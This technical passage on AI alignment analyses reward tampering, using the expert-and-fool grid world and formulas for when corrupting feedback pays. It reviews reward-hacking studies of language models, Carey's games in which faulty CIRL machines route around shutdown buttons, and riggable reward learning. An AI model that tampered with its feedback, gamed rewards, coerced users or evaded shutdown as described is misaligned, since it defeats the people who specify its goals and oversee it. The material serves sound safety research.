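In the grid world with the truthful expert and the fool who reports +1 for everything, the feedback on both items is 0 until the agent visits the expert or the fool, so the agent earns no reward for collecting items before then. Everitt and Hutter call the reward model *naive* because it treats either report as true. The agent's reward therefore depends on the reported weights, even when they differ from the true weights that determine the user's benefit.

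A rough calculation shows the agent's incentive to visit the fool. Suppose there is one diamond and one rock, the expert and the fool are equally easy to reach, and the agent has time to push in every object that earns reward. The user's weights have four equally likely combinations.

| User's weights (diamond, rock) | Reward after asking the expert | Reward after asking the fool | User's benefit after the agent asks the fool |
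|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After the agent asks the expert, its reward equals the user's benefit. Asking the fool instead doubles the agent's average reward and reduces the user's average benefit to zero. But this comparison assumes that tampering takes no extra effort, since the agent has to ask somebody in any case, and it ignores how hard each item is to collect.

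### The simplified version

In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter remove the grid and specify every probability. The agent stays in one place, and with each action it asks the expert, asks the fool, or tries to collect a rock or a diamond. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and the fool now always says "rock". An episode has three states, three rewards and two actions, as in the earlier diagrams. The state records the result of the last action, and ∅ stands for no feedback.

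| Variable | Condition | Value and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Θ* | none | rock 0.5, diamond 0.5 |
| S₁ | none | expert 1 |
| Sᵢ₊₁ | Aᵢ is rock, expert or fool | same as Aᵢ 1 |
| Sᵢ₊₁ | Aᵢ is diamond | diamond 0.25, none 0.75 |
| Dᵢ | Sᵢ is expert | same as Θ* 1 |
| Dᵢ | Sᵢ is fool | rock 1 |
| Dᵢ | Sᵢ is rock, diamond or none | ∅ 1 |
| Rᵢ | Sᵢ matches the latest feedback other than ∅ | 1, with certainty |
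| Rᵢ | Sᵢ does not match it | 0, with certainty |

The expert gives feedback at the start of the episode, so the agent begins with a true report of what the user wants. Asking the fool therefore takes a step that the agent could have spent collecting. But the fool's false answer remains in effect until other feedback replaces it, so the agent loses one step and benefits at every later step.

### What the two policies earn

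Suppose the user wants diamonds, so D₁ = diamond. One policy uses both actions to look for diamonds. The other asks the fool and then collects a rock.

| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Total reward the naive agent expects | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for diamonds twice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask the fool, then take a rock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

R₁ is 0 under both policies because the first state contains no item. A diamond search succeeds a quarter of the time, so the expected reward is 0.25 at each of the next two steps. After a visit to the fool, the latest feedback is "rock" and rocks are always available, so the last reward is certain to be 1. No policy has a higher total expected reward than this, so a standard agent with this reward model asks the fool. A learner that knows how the fool behaves would ignore the fool's answer, and agents with certain other objectives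 would assign a value of 0 to the policy of asking the fool.

The whole gain from tampering comes through A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₃, since the agent collects no item while it talks to the fool. For the same reason, the second action's path, A₂ → S₃ → D₃ → R₃, adds nothing. With one action left, the agent expects 0.25 from searching for a diamond and 0 from talking to the fool.

When the user wants rocks, the agent collects two, earns 2 and has no reason to visit the fool. Across both kinds of user, tampering lowers the average benefit only from 1.25 to 1, but users who want diamonds lose all of their benefit. The language models that Williams and Carroll trained also treated users differently, though they targeted the users who were easiest to manipulate rather than those whose wishes were hardest to satisfy. In both cases, an average over all users understates the harm to those who are targeted.

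If diamond searches succeeded 75% of the time, honest work would earn 1.5 and tampering would still earn 1. The agent would therefore not tamper, even though the influence diagram would be the same.

### Longer episodes and harder tasks

Everitt and Hutter calculate only the three-state case. The formulas that follow extend their example and do not come from their paper.

Let the episode have *m* states, and so *m* − 1 actions, and let *p* be the chance that a diamond search succeeds. For a user who wants diamonds, honest work earns (*m* − 1)*p*. Tampering uses the first action on the fool and earns 1 with each of the remaining *m* − 2. Tampering therefore pays when

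*m* − 2 > (*m* − 1)*p*, or equivalently *p* < (*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1).

Comparing these two policies is enough, because an agent that is going to ask the fool should do it first. Every step after the visit earns 1 instead of *p*.

| States *m* | Tampering pays if *p* is below | Gain from tampering at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 2.75 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 6.5 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 74 |

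The condition can also be written as (*m* − 1)(1 − *p*) > 1. The left side is the number of failed searches an honest agent should expect, and the right side is the one step that tampering takes. A longer episode or a harder task raises the number of failures, so either can make tampering worthwhile. An agent that finds diamonds 90% of the time breaks even by tampering in an episode with ten actions and gains by tampering in one with eleven.

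Strictly, *m* depends on how many later rewards the agent counts. An agent that maximizes only its next reward compares *p* with 0 and never visits the fool, however long the episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this dependence in a small grid world where a camera ends the episode when it sees a block enter a hole. The agent earns 1 per block and loses 0.01 per step. It can push one block in front of the camera and then put both blocks in the hole. The second block's reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so an agent that plans far enough ahead to collect it gains by blocking the camera. Agents with longer planning horizons blocked the camera, while an agent that planned one step ahead, guided by an overseer's approval, did the task as intended. The camera supplies the reward function's input rather than human feedback, but the agent faces the same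 choice between losing some reward now and gaining more later.

The evidence on harder tasks comes from language models and concerns reward hacking in general. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on standard and hard variants of the same tasks. The hard variants kept the same shortcuts but required more honest work. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard variants. No model exploited the shortcuts less often on the hard variants. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0 to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in text games with planted answer files and bugs. For most models and games, cheating became more frequent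 as the games got harder, for example with fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Both experiments in effect lower *p* while keeping the shortcuts equally easy to reach, and the results go in the direction the formula predicts.

Evidence on task length is harder to interpret, because long tasks differ from short ones in other ways. In Thaman's chains of linked tasks, exploit rates jumped at the fifth step and then leveled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the model couldn't check. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking in coding tasks and found a worst-case gap of 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, mainly attributing this to the growing number of parts that have to work together. Roth and colleagues found that models playing ten games of Wordle with a continuous memory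 often needed several games to discover the answer file, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The formula leaves out the time needed for discovery, since its agent knows about the fool from the start.

*SpecBench* also found that less capable models tended to hack more. This fits the formula, because a weaker agent has a lower *p*. But greater capability may also make tampering quicker or more reliable, so it doesn't make an agent safe in general.

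### Costs and failed attempts

Real tampering may be expensive, slow or unsuccessful. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, in units of reward, and works with probability *q*. If it fails, the fool says nothing, the expert's report stays in force and the agent goes back to looking for diamonds. By trying, the agent gives up one search, worth *p*, and pays *c*. With probability *q*, it then gains 1 − *p* at each of the *m* − 2 later steps. Tampering pays when

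*q*(*m* − 2)(1 − *p*) > *p* + *c*.

Solving for *p* gives the new threshold:

*p* < (*q*(*m* − 2) − *c*) / (1 + *q*(*m* − 2)).

When *q* = 1 and *c* = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. The threshold holds even if the agent can try again after a failure, because an agent with fewer steps left has less to gain from another attempt.

If a failed attempt ends the episode instead, perhaps because someone notices and shuts the agent down, tampering earns *q*(*m* − 2) − *c* in total, and the threshold falls to (*q*(*m* − 2) − *c*)/(*m* − 1).

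| Tampering | Pays if *p* is below, *m* = 3 | Pays if *p* is below, *m* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and certain to work | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Costs 0.5 and is certain to work | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Free, works half the time, failure is harmless | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Free, works half the time, failure ends the episode | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In the longer episode, a defense that stops half of all attempts halves the threshold if the agent loses the rest of the episode after a failed attempt, but hardly matters if the agent can continue. A fixed penalty also deters less as episodes lengthen. At *p* = 0.25, a penalty of 0.5 just removes the gain with three states, but with eleven states the penalty would have to be 6.5.

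*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a penalty for tampering on a reinforcement learning agent that could press a tampering button instead of doing its task. With no penalty, 1 of 20 training runs solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 did, and with penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did. The calculated break-even penalty for the optimal policy in a smaller grid was 0.0114, which falls between the 0.01 at which most runs failed and the 0.1 at which all succeeded. At 0.01, the optimal policy pressed the button once at the start of an episode, but the trained agents kept pressing it throughout, and most failed the task. Even at 0.1, they learned the task more slowly than agents without a button. A designer who relies on a break-even calculation should therefore set the penalty well above the calculated value.

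Tampering can also take more than one step. If it takes *k* steps and always works, it is worthwhile when *p* < 1 − *k*/(*m* − 1). At *p* = 0.5, a 40-step exploit is worthwhile only in an episode of more than 80 actions. Some exploit attempts in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of software tasks that take agents hours, took 30 or 40 steps. Attempted exploits still used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None earned any reward, so *q* was 0 and tampering was never worthwhile. Agents nevertheless attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks audited. An agent can only act on its own estimate of *q*, so even a perfect defense won't deter an agent that expects it to fail.

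Making the shortcut harder to use reduces how often models take it. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer at six levels of difficulty, from a location named in the instructions to an encrypted file among decoys, and cheating fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted file access and verified each step. This cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed task success.

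Designers can also limit the gain from tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent that earns reward for each paperclip a sensor counts and could tamper with the sensor. It proposes capping the reward per step at a high estimate of what the agent could really produce. The agent still loses production by tampering, but the cap limits what it gains, which should suppress tampering in some cases, according to the paper. A cap fails in the expert-and-fool example, where reward can never exceed 1 per step but honest searches average only 0.25, so tampering still increases the agent's total reward. A cap works best when honest work already earns close to the maximum, so the designer needs to know roughly how much honest work can achieve. The paper suggests letting people revise the cap during the agent's lifetime.

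## Drawing feedback as evidence about the human's goal

Penalties, locked files and reward caps leave the tampering path in place and make it less profitable. Another approach removes the arrow from feedback to reward. The reward depends on the intended reward parameter itself,

Rᵢ = R(Sᵢ; Θ*),

and feedback is only evidence about Θ*. Forging it is then like holding a match under a thermometer: the reading goes up, but the house gets no warmer.

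Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a scheme of this kind in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). A human and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function that only the human knows, so the machine has to infer it from what the human does. Everitt and colleagues count CIRL as one example of a wider class of *direct learning* agents, which learn about Θ* from whatever data the user provides.

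The human is part of the machine's environment, so the human's actions are chance nodes. Giving the human decision nodes changes the analysis, because people who know a machine is learning from them may act to teach it.

### Comparing the arrows

In the direct learning diagram, each action leads to a new state and new feedback:

Sᵢ₊₁ ~ T(· | Sᵢ, Aᵢ)

Dᵢ₊₁ ~ P(· | Θ*, Sᵢ, Aᵢ)

T gives the probabilities of the next state. The CIRL diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2019 has the human's actions in place of the feedback. Let Hᵢ be the human's action at step i. It depends on Θ* and the current state, and it helps to determine the next state:

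Hᵢ ~ P(· | Θ*, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ₊₁ ~ T(· | Sᵢ, Hᵢ, Aᵢ)

In the following table, "feedback" means Dᵢ in the first two schemes and Hᵢ in CIRL.

| Arrow | Reward modeling | Direct learning | CIRL (2019 drawing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θ* → feedback | yes | yes | yes |
| Θ* → reward | no | yes | yes |
| Feedback → reward | yes | no | no |
| Feedback → later states | no | no | yes |
| Feedback → agent's later actions (information link) | in the state drawing | yes | yes |

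Another difference is that CIRL and direct learning, unlike reward modeling, give the agent no number for its reward, because nothing measures Θ*. An agent that is 90% sure the user wants diamonds, and has just put one in the goal area, has earned a reward of either 1 or 0 and may never learn which. It can still plan by averaging over its beliefs, which gives an expected reward of 0.9.

Feedback affects an agent that treats it as evidence only by changing the agent's beliefs about the human's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the machine's belief about the reward parameter, except that the human's policy can also depend on the parameter's true value, which the human knows. The machine therefore doesn't need to remember how it formed its belief.

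### Why forging the evidence does not pay

Suppose the agent's first action falsifies the feedback D₂. In the direct learning diagram with three steps, the false data have only one way forward:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

This is an information path, so the agent can gain only by making D₂ more informative.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that direct learning agents may have an incentive to make the data more informative about Θ*, but no other incentive to influence it. This conclusion requires three assumptions, each of which rules out certain arrows in the influence diagram.

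- *Feedback does not affect states.* If pressing the approval button also unlocked a store of diamonds, the agent could seek approval for the sake of the diamonds.
- *Feedback tells the agent nothing about state transitions.* Suppose the user knows which tunnels flood and objects whenever the agent heads for one. The agent could then provoke objections in order to map the tunnels.
- *Rewards do not depend on feedback.* If the user dislikes answering questions, each answer lowers the reward directly, and the agent has a reason to avoid answers whatever they would reveal.

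Without arrows from feedback to states or rewards, every path from feedback to reward passes through the agent's actions. Under the assumption about transitions, the data are then useful only as information about Θ*.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) develops methods for solving such games at a larger scale, and argues that the games could remove the incentives for deception in RLHF. The missing arrow from feedback to reward is a good reason to expect this, but only for deception that works by corrupting the feedback, and only where the three assumptions hold.

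### When the agent wants to know too much

An incentive to learn what the user wants is usually desirable. It gives the agent a reason to keep the user able to provide feedback, and an agent that is unsure what the user wants may also be more careful about side effects. But Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

The expert-and-fool example can show how valuable an answer might be. Suppose the agent has no evidence about whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, and has 100 actions left. As before, a diamond search succeeds a quarter of the time. If the agent only collects rocks, it expects a total reward of 50. If it uses one action to learn for certain which one the user wants, it expects (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 from each of the other 99, or about 61.9 in total. It would therefore force an unwilling user to answer unless it assigned a penalty of more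 than about 11.9 to doing so.

How much reward the agent loses by coercing the user depends on which reward functions it considers possible. If those functions depend only on rocks and diamonds, the user's distress doesn't reduce the reward. If they all include a heavy penalty for coercion, the agent has a reason to ask politely or do without the answer. The diagram is the same in both cases and has no tampering path.

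### When the human's actions also move things

CIRL does not satisfy the assumption that feedback leaves the state alone. In the original definition, the next state depends on the actions of both players, and the 2019 drawing keeps this arrow. The diagram therefore contains the path

A₁ → S₂ → H₂ → S₃ → R₃,

which goes through the human's action but not through a later action of the machine. The machine may have an incentive to steer the human for the physical effect of what the human does.

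Suppose the user can carry objects too, and the machine is almost certain that the user wants diamonds. It leaves a diamond in a doorway, and the user carries it to the goal area to clear the way. The machine learns little from this, since the user would have moved a rock in the same way, but it gains a diamond in the goal area.

This counts as a tampering incentive by the graphical definition, but it is much less worrying than the incentive to visit the fool. The reward still depends on Θ*, so steering increases the expected reward only if the machine expects the result to be something the human wants. A well-specified machine would also take into account that an action it has arranged reveals less about the person's wishes. The danger is greatest when the machine is confident but wrong, because it may then maneuver people into working toward a goal they don't have.

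The original definition departs from the assumptions in another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. Read literally, this lets the human's action affect the reward directly, which gives the shorter path A₁ → S₂ → H₂ → R₂. The 2019 drawing omits this path because its rewards depend only on states and Θ*.

A designer can limit the problem by giving the human two nodes at each step, one for messages and one for physical actions. The messages can satisfy the assumption if only the machine reads them and they affect nothing else. The physical actions still provide evidence about the human's goal, and the machine may still have an incentive to influence them.

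### What the designer has to supply

A direct learning agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When feedback depends on the current state, as in the expert-and-fool example, the rule reads

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(D₁ | θ, S₁) × P(D₂ | θ, S₂) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability the agent assigns to each reward parameter before it has any feedback. The other factors are the *likelihood*, the assumed probability of each piece of feedback given the situation and what the human wants.

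An agent can learn from experience how its actions change the states it observes, but it cannot learn the likelihood this way because Θ* never appears in its data. Suppose a user keeps asking for rocks. One hypothesis is that the user wants rocks and says so, and another is that the user wants diamonds and always says the opposite. Both predict the same words, so further requests cannot distinguish them. The designer has to rule out the second hypothesis or make it improbable in advance.

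Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyze an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, and an agent with this belief has an incentive to take over the feedback channel. A direct learning agent could reach the same conclusion if its prior allows for this interpretation, even though its diagram has no arrow from feedback to reward.

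For feedback that consists of human actions, a common likelihood is the *Boltzmann model*:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* if the reward parameter is θ. The number β measures how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action, or to choosing evenly among the best actions if several are tied. If picking up the item the user wants is worth 1 and picking up the other item is worth −1, the user makes the right choice 88% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 1.1.

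The usual version computes Q as if the person were working alone, which can leave the person unable to correct the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block and then the robot places the last one.

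Someone working alone on the first shape would have to put the next block at the side, while someone working on the second could start in either place. If the person always chooses well, a block at the side therefore has probability 1 under the first shape and ½ under the second. Let *b* be the robot's prior probability for the first shape. After a block at the side, it rises to

2*b* / (1 + *b*).

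At *b* = 0.25 this is only 0.4, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the second shape. Whenever *b* is below ⅓, someone who wants the first shape has no move that produces it, however rational the robot assumes them to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this problem by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal.

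Tampered feedback creates a different difficulty. The Boltzmann model describes someone pursuing what they want, and Everitt and colleagues point out that corrupted data need not fit that description. The fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, and when a city's AI votes for itself, the vote isn't any resident's choice. To represent the fool correctly, the designer must assign "rock" a probability of 1 under both values of θ. The factors then cancel in Bayes' rule, and the agent learns nothing from the answer. This works for a fool the designer knows about, but the designer would have to specify a suitable likelihood for every way an agent might corrupt the feedback, including ways nobody has thought of.

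### When the reward function contains an error

The designer also supplies the form of the reward function and leaves only Θ* unknown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how an error in this form affects the machine's response to a shutdown command. At each step the human recommends an action, and the machine sees it and decides what to do. In some states, called *button states*, the machine can shut itself down for a reward of 0.

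The human's reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first game, the machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The machine has the correct reward function in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, because of a programmer's sign error, its function values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. The machine has the correct prior for θ, but its model doesn't include the possibility that its function is wrong. For each game, Carey asks whether any strategy would give the human a positive expected reward.

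Without an off switch, none would. The faulty machine values the risky route at 2 or 54, so it always takes that route. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ = 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected total by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't make up the loss.

Putting a button state on the risky route doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey. An instruction to shut down is evidence about θ, but the faulty machine prefers to carry on under either value of θ, so the evidence cannot change its decision. The theorems that guarantee obedience from uncertain machines do not apply here, because they assume that the machine has correct beliefs about θ.

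Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown command and tries several variations.

| Variation | What the faulty machine does | Can the human expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can't avoid the button state | shuts down when told | yes, at least 0.9 |
| It can go around the button state | goes around it | no |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does a correct machine | no, exactly 0 |
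| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and going around costs a little | shuts down when told | yes, at least 0.9 |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and going around earns a little | goes around it | no |

The figure of 0.9 comes from recommending the safe route and then, if the machine takes the risky one, ordering it to shut down. A correct machine gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0. The last two rows test *utility indifference*, which means compensating a machine for whatever it loses by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button has a trivial drawback, but fails if avoiding it has a trivial benefit. Carey considers a benefit just as realistic, since the machine might find another use for the button's hardware.

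A *corrigible* system is one that accepts correction. The games violate all four conditions for corrigibility that Carey takes from earlier work: the system should shut down when told, should not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, should not press it itself, and should create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

Checking the machine's model of the human before trusting it may still miss an error. One proposal has the machine obey for a trial period and act on its own judgment afterward only if it has predicted the human's instructions accurately. Carey imagines a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. The human seems to it to recommend the same action every time, so it predicts perfectly, passes the test and then does harm indefinitely.

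*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later forum post, shows that obedience can fail even without a programming error. A contributor to the post argues in the discussion that any design fails if someone programs it wrongly, and adds that, as far as they know, CIRL's creators never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. The post's example needs no such error. In a game of 100 rounds, the machine proposes an action worth −1, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine correctly infers that the action is bad, but stays on because it may still learn of a better one. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this version. If each question takes up the human's time, however, the best machine will sometimes act without asking.

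Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must have no incentive to disable the module and a small incentive to keep it, which Carey thinks is feasible within CIRL. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward signal can satisfy a full list of corrigibility conditions in every environment of a class where the agent can shut down or rewire its reward. It therefore uses several reward signals in strict order of priority, so that the task reward counts only after the safety rewards rule out forbidden actions.

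### When the likelihood contains an error

A wrong likelihood can do damage even if the reward function is right. Everitt and Hutter mention a direct learning agent that treats the expert and the fool as equally credible. The calculation below extends their three-state example and does not come from their paper.

Suppose the designer assumes that the expert and the fool each name the right item 90% of the time, independently. In fact, the expert is always right and the fool always says "rock". The user wants diamonds, and the expert says so at the start. The agent then gives diamonds a probability of 0.9 and has two actions left.

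| Plan | Expected reward, by the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Look for diamonds twice | 2 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Take two rocks | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Ask the fool, then take the better option | 0.82 × 0.247 + 0.18 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29 |

In the last row, 0.82 is the probability the agent gives to the fool agreeing with the expert. If the fool agreed, the agent would be almost certain that the human wants diamonds, and one search would be worth 0.247. If the fool disagreed, the two reports would cancel out and leave the agent at 50/50, so a rock would be worth 0.5 and a diamond search only 0.125. The agent does not plan to ask the fool because asking uses up an action and is worth less than searching.

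But the agent may hear from the fool anyway, for instance if the fool volunteers an opinion. The fool says "rock", the agent's belief falls to 50/50, and it collects rocks for a user who wants diamonds. The user ends up as badly off as if the agent had corrupted the feedback, even though it had no incentive to do so.

Longer episodes give the agent a reason to ask for a second opinion. With six states and five actions, the agent expects 5 × 0.225 ≈ 1.13 from looking for diamonds throughout, and 4 × 0.2925 = 1.17 from asking first and then acting on the answer. It therefore seeks more information, as expected from the diagram, but it has no preference between the expert and the fool because it considers them equally reliable. If it chooses the fool, it spends the other four actions on rocks and the user gets nothing, compared with an expected 1.25 from five diamond searches.

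So far the agent has used the same wrong probabilities to predict the fool's answer and to interpret it. Suppose instead that it has learned that the fool always says "rock", but still interprets the answer with the designer's 90%. It can now predict that a visit will leave it at 50/50, so that it values a rock at 0.5. If it scores each plan by the beliefs it will hold afterward, visiting the fool scores 0.5 and looking for diamonds scores 0.45, even in the three-state episode. Everitt and Hutter's algorithm for these agents scores plans this way, by simulating future feedback and inferring Θ* from it. The simulation and the inference therefore have to use the same probabilities, or the agent may have a reason to mislead itself.

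## Testing whether the agent can steer what it learns

An agent that scores its plans by the beliefs it will hold afterward may gain by misleading itself. An influence diagram's arrows alone don't show whether it can, because that also depends on the rule that turns feedback into beliefs. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tests this rule by comparing what the agent should expect to learn under different policies. If the expectation changes with the policy, the agent can steer its learning toward a reward that is easier to obtain.

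### Two properties of a learning process

A *history*, h = a₁o₁…aₙoₙ, is the record of all the actions and observations in an episode. A reward function R gives each history a total reward. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, gives each history a probability distribution over reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition covers Bayesian inference, a fitted reward model, and an agent that writes down a goal and then adopts it.

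Armstrong and colleagues describe a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, so the child gets more reward after hearing "banker".

The agent has a prior ξ over environments μ, which here specify what each parent would say. After a history h, the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, is

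e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history h_m, the expectation

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. With only two candidates, "unriggable" means that no policy changes the expected final probability of either one.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. There must be a rule η that gives each environment a reward function, or a distribution over several, such that

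P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The reward function then depends only on the environment, and the history is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
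| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

The child follows the same rule in every row, so the result depends on the prior as well as the rule. The second row fails the stricter condition because of the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, asking the mother makes the child certain about banking and asking the father makes the child certain about medicine, so η would have to assign both the banker function and the doctor function to the same world.

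### Why a Bayesian agent can't plan to move its beliefs

Everitt and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent can never plan to change its beliefs in one direction rather than another. To see why, take an agent that learns Θ* by Bayes' rule, and average its final belief in some value θ over all the histories its policy might produce:

Σ_h P(h | π) P(θ | h) = Σ_h P(h, θ | π) = P(θ).

The first step multiplies the probability of a history by the probability of θ given that history to get their joint probability. The posterior P(θ | h) does not depend on π, because the probabilities of the agent's own choices are the same under every θ and cancel in Bayes' rule. The second step sums over all histories, which leaves the prior probability of θ. The policy can't change this prior, since no arrow leads from an action to Θ*. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior under every policy.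 The same holds later in the episode, with the agent's current belief in place of the prior.

Armstrong calls this property *conservation of expected evidence* in his introduction to the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020). The derivation also proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Replacing θ with μ shows that no policy changes the expected probability of any environment, and η converts those probabilities into probabilities of reward functions in fixed proportions.

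### Applying the test to the expert and the fool

Suppose the simplified expert-and-fool episode starts without the expert's opening report. The user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the agent can ask either the truthful expert or the fool, who always says "rock". The table gives the expected weight on "rock" after one question.

| Learning rule | Ask the expert | Ask the fool |
|---|---|---|
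| Take the answer at face value | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Update correctly by Bayes' rule | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The face-value rule is riggable, because the agent can double the expected weight on "rock" by choosing whom to ask. The Bayesian agent learns the truth from the expert and nothing from the fool, and its expected belief is 0.5 whichever one it asks.

The face-value rule fails the condition even with the opening report, because the condition applies to partial histories too. After the expert has said "diamond", the weight on "rock" is 0. Visiting the fool raises it to 1 under the face-value rule but leaves it at 0 under the Bayesian rule.

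The test uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. For example, the earlier agent assumes that the expert and the fool are each 90% accurate, and it has heard "diamond" from the expert. If it also uses the 90% figure to predict the fool's answer, its expected belief in diamonds after visiting the fool is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5, or 0.9, the same as before the visit. The process passes the test, even though the fool's real answer would mislead the agent. If the agent predicts the fool's answer correctly and uses the 90% figure only to interpret it, the process is riggable. Passing the test therefore rules out planned self-deception, but the agent's protection from honest error still depends on how accurate its likelihood is.

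Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in the Alignment Newsletter (2020), blames an imperfect update rule for the problem. In his example, a robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and "infers" that she likes apples. Alice does prefer apples, but the robot would have arranged the same evidence if she had preferred bananas.

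Giving the agent a new action can also make a sound process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting authorized users, whom it recognizes by a password, to the private part of a forum. The process is still uninfluenceable when the bot starts asking users for the password. But once the bot can send messages, it has an incentive to reveal the password while supposedly asking for it.

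### How rigging leads to a sure loss

The agent in this framework maximizes the expected reward under whichever function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions.

| Choice | Banker function | Doctor function | Function the child ends up with |
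|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Both candidate functions rank asking the father higher. The child still asks the mother, because asking her scores 9 by the banker function, while asking the father scores 1 by the doctor function.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if, from some history onward, another policy is guaranteed to do better by every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if some *relabeling* of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabeling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages. A riggable process may therefore cause no certain loss with its present reward functions, but the same way of learning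 would cause one with some other reward functions.

The paper also describes agents trained on a small grid with a parent on either side of the start, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. In one setup, the agent's model already implies that the mother will say "banker". Going straight to the money would earn 9.9, but the agent walks to the mother first and earns 9.5, because only her actual answer switches its reward function to banking.

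In another setup, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent learns never to ask. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions, so it takes the money and earns a nominal 4.9. Under the doctor function, it earns −0.1 but could have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope. This failure is worrying for online feedback because the agent avoids the question that would correct it.

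### When the two properties coincide

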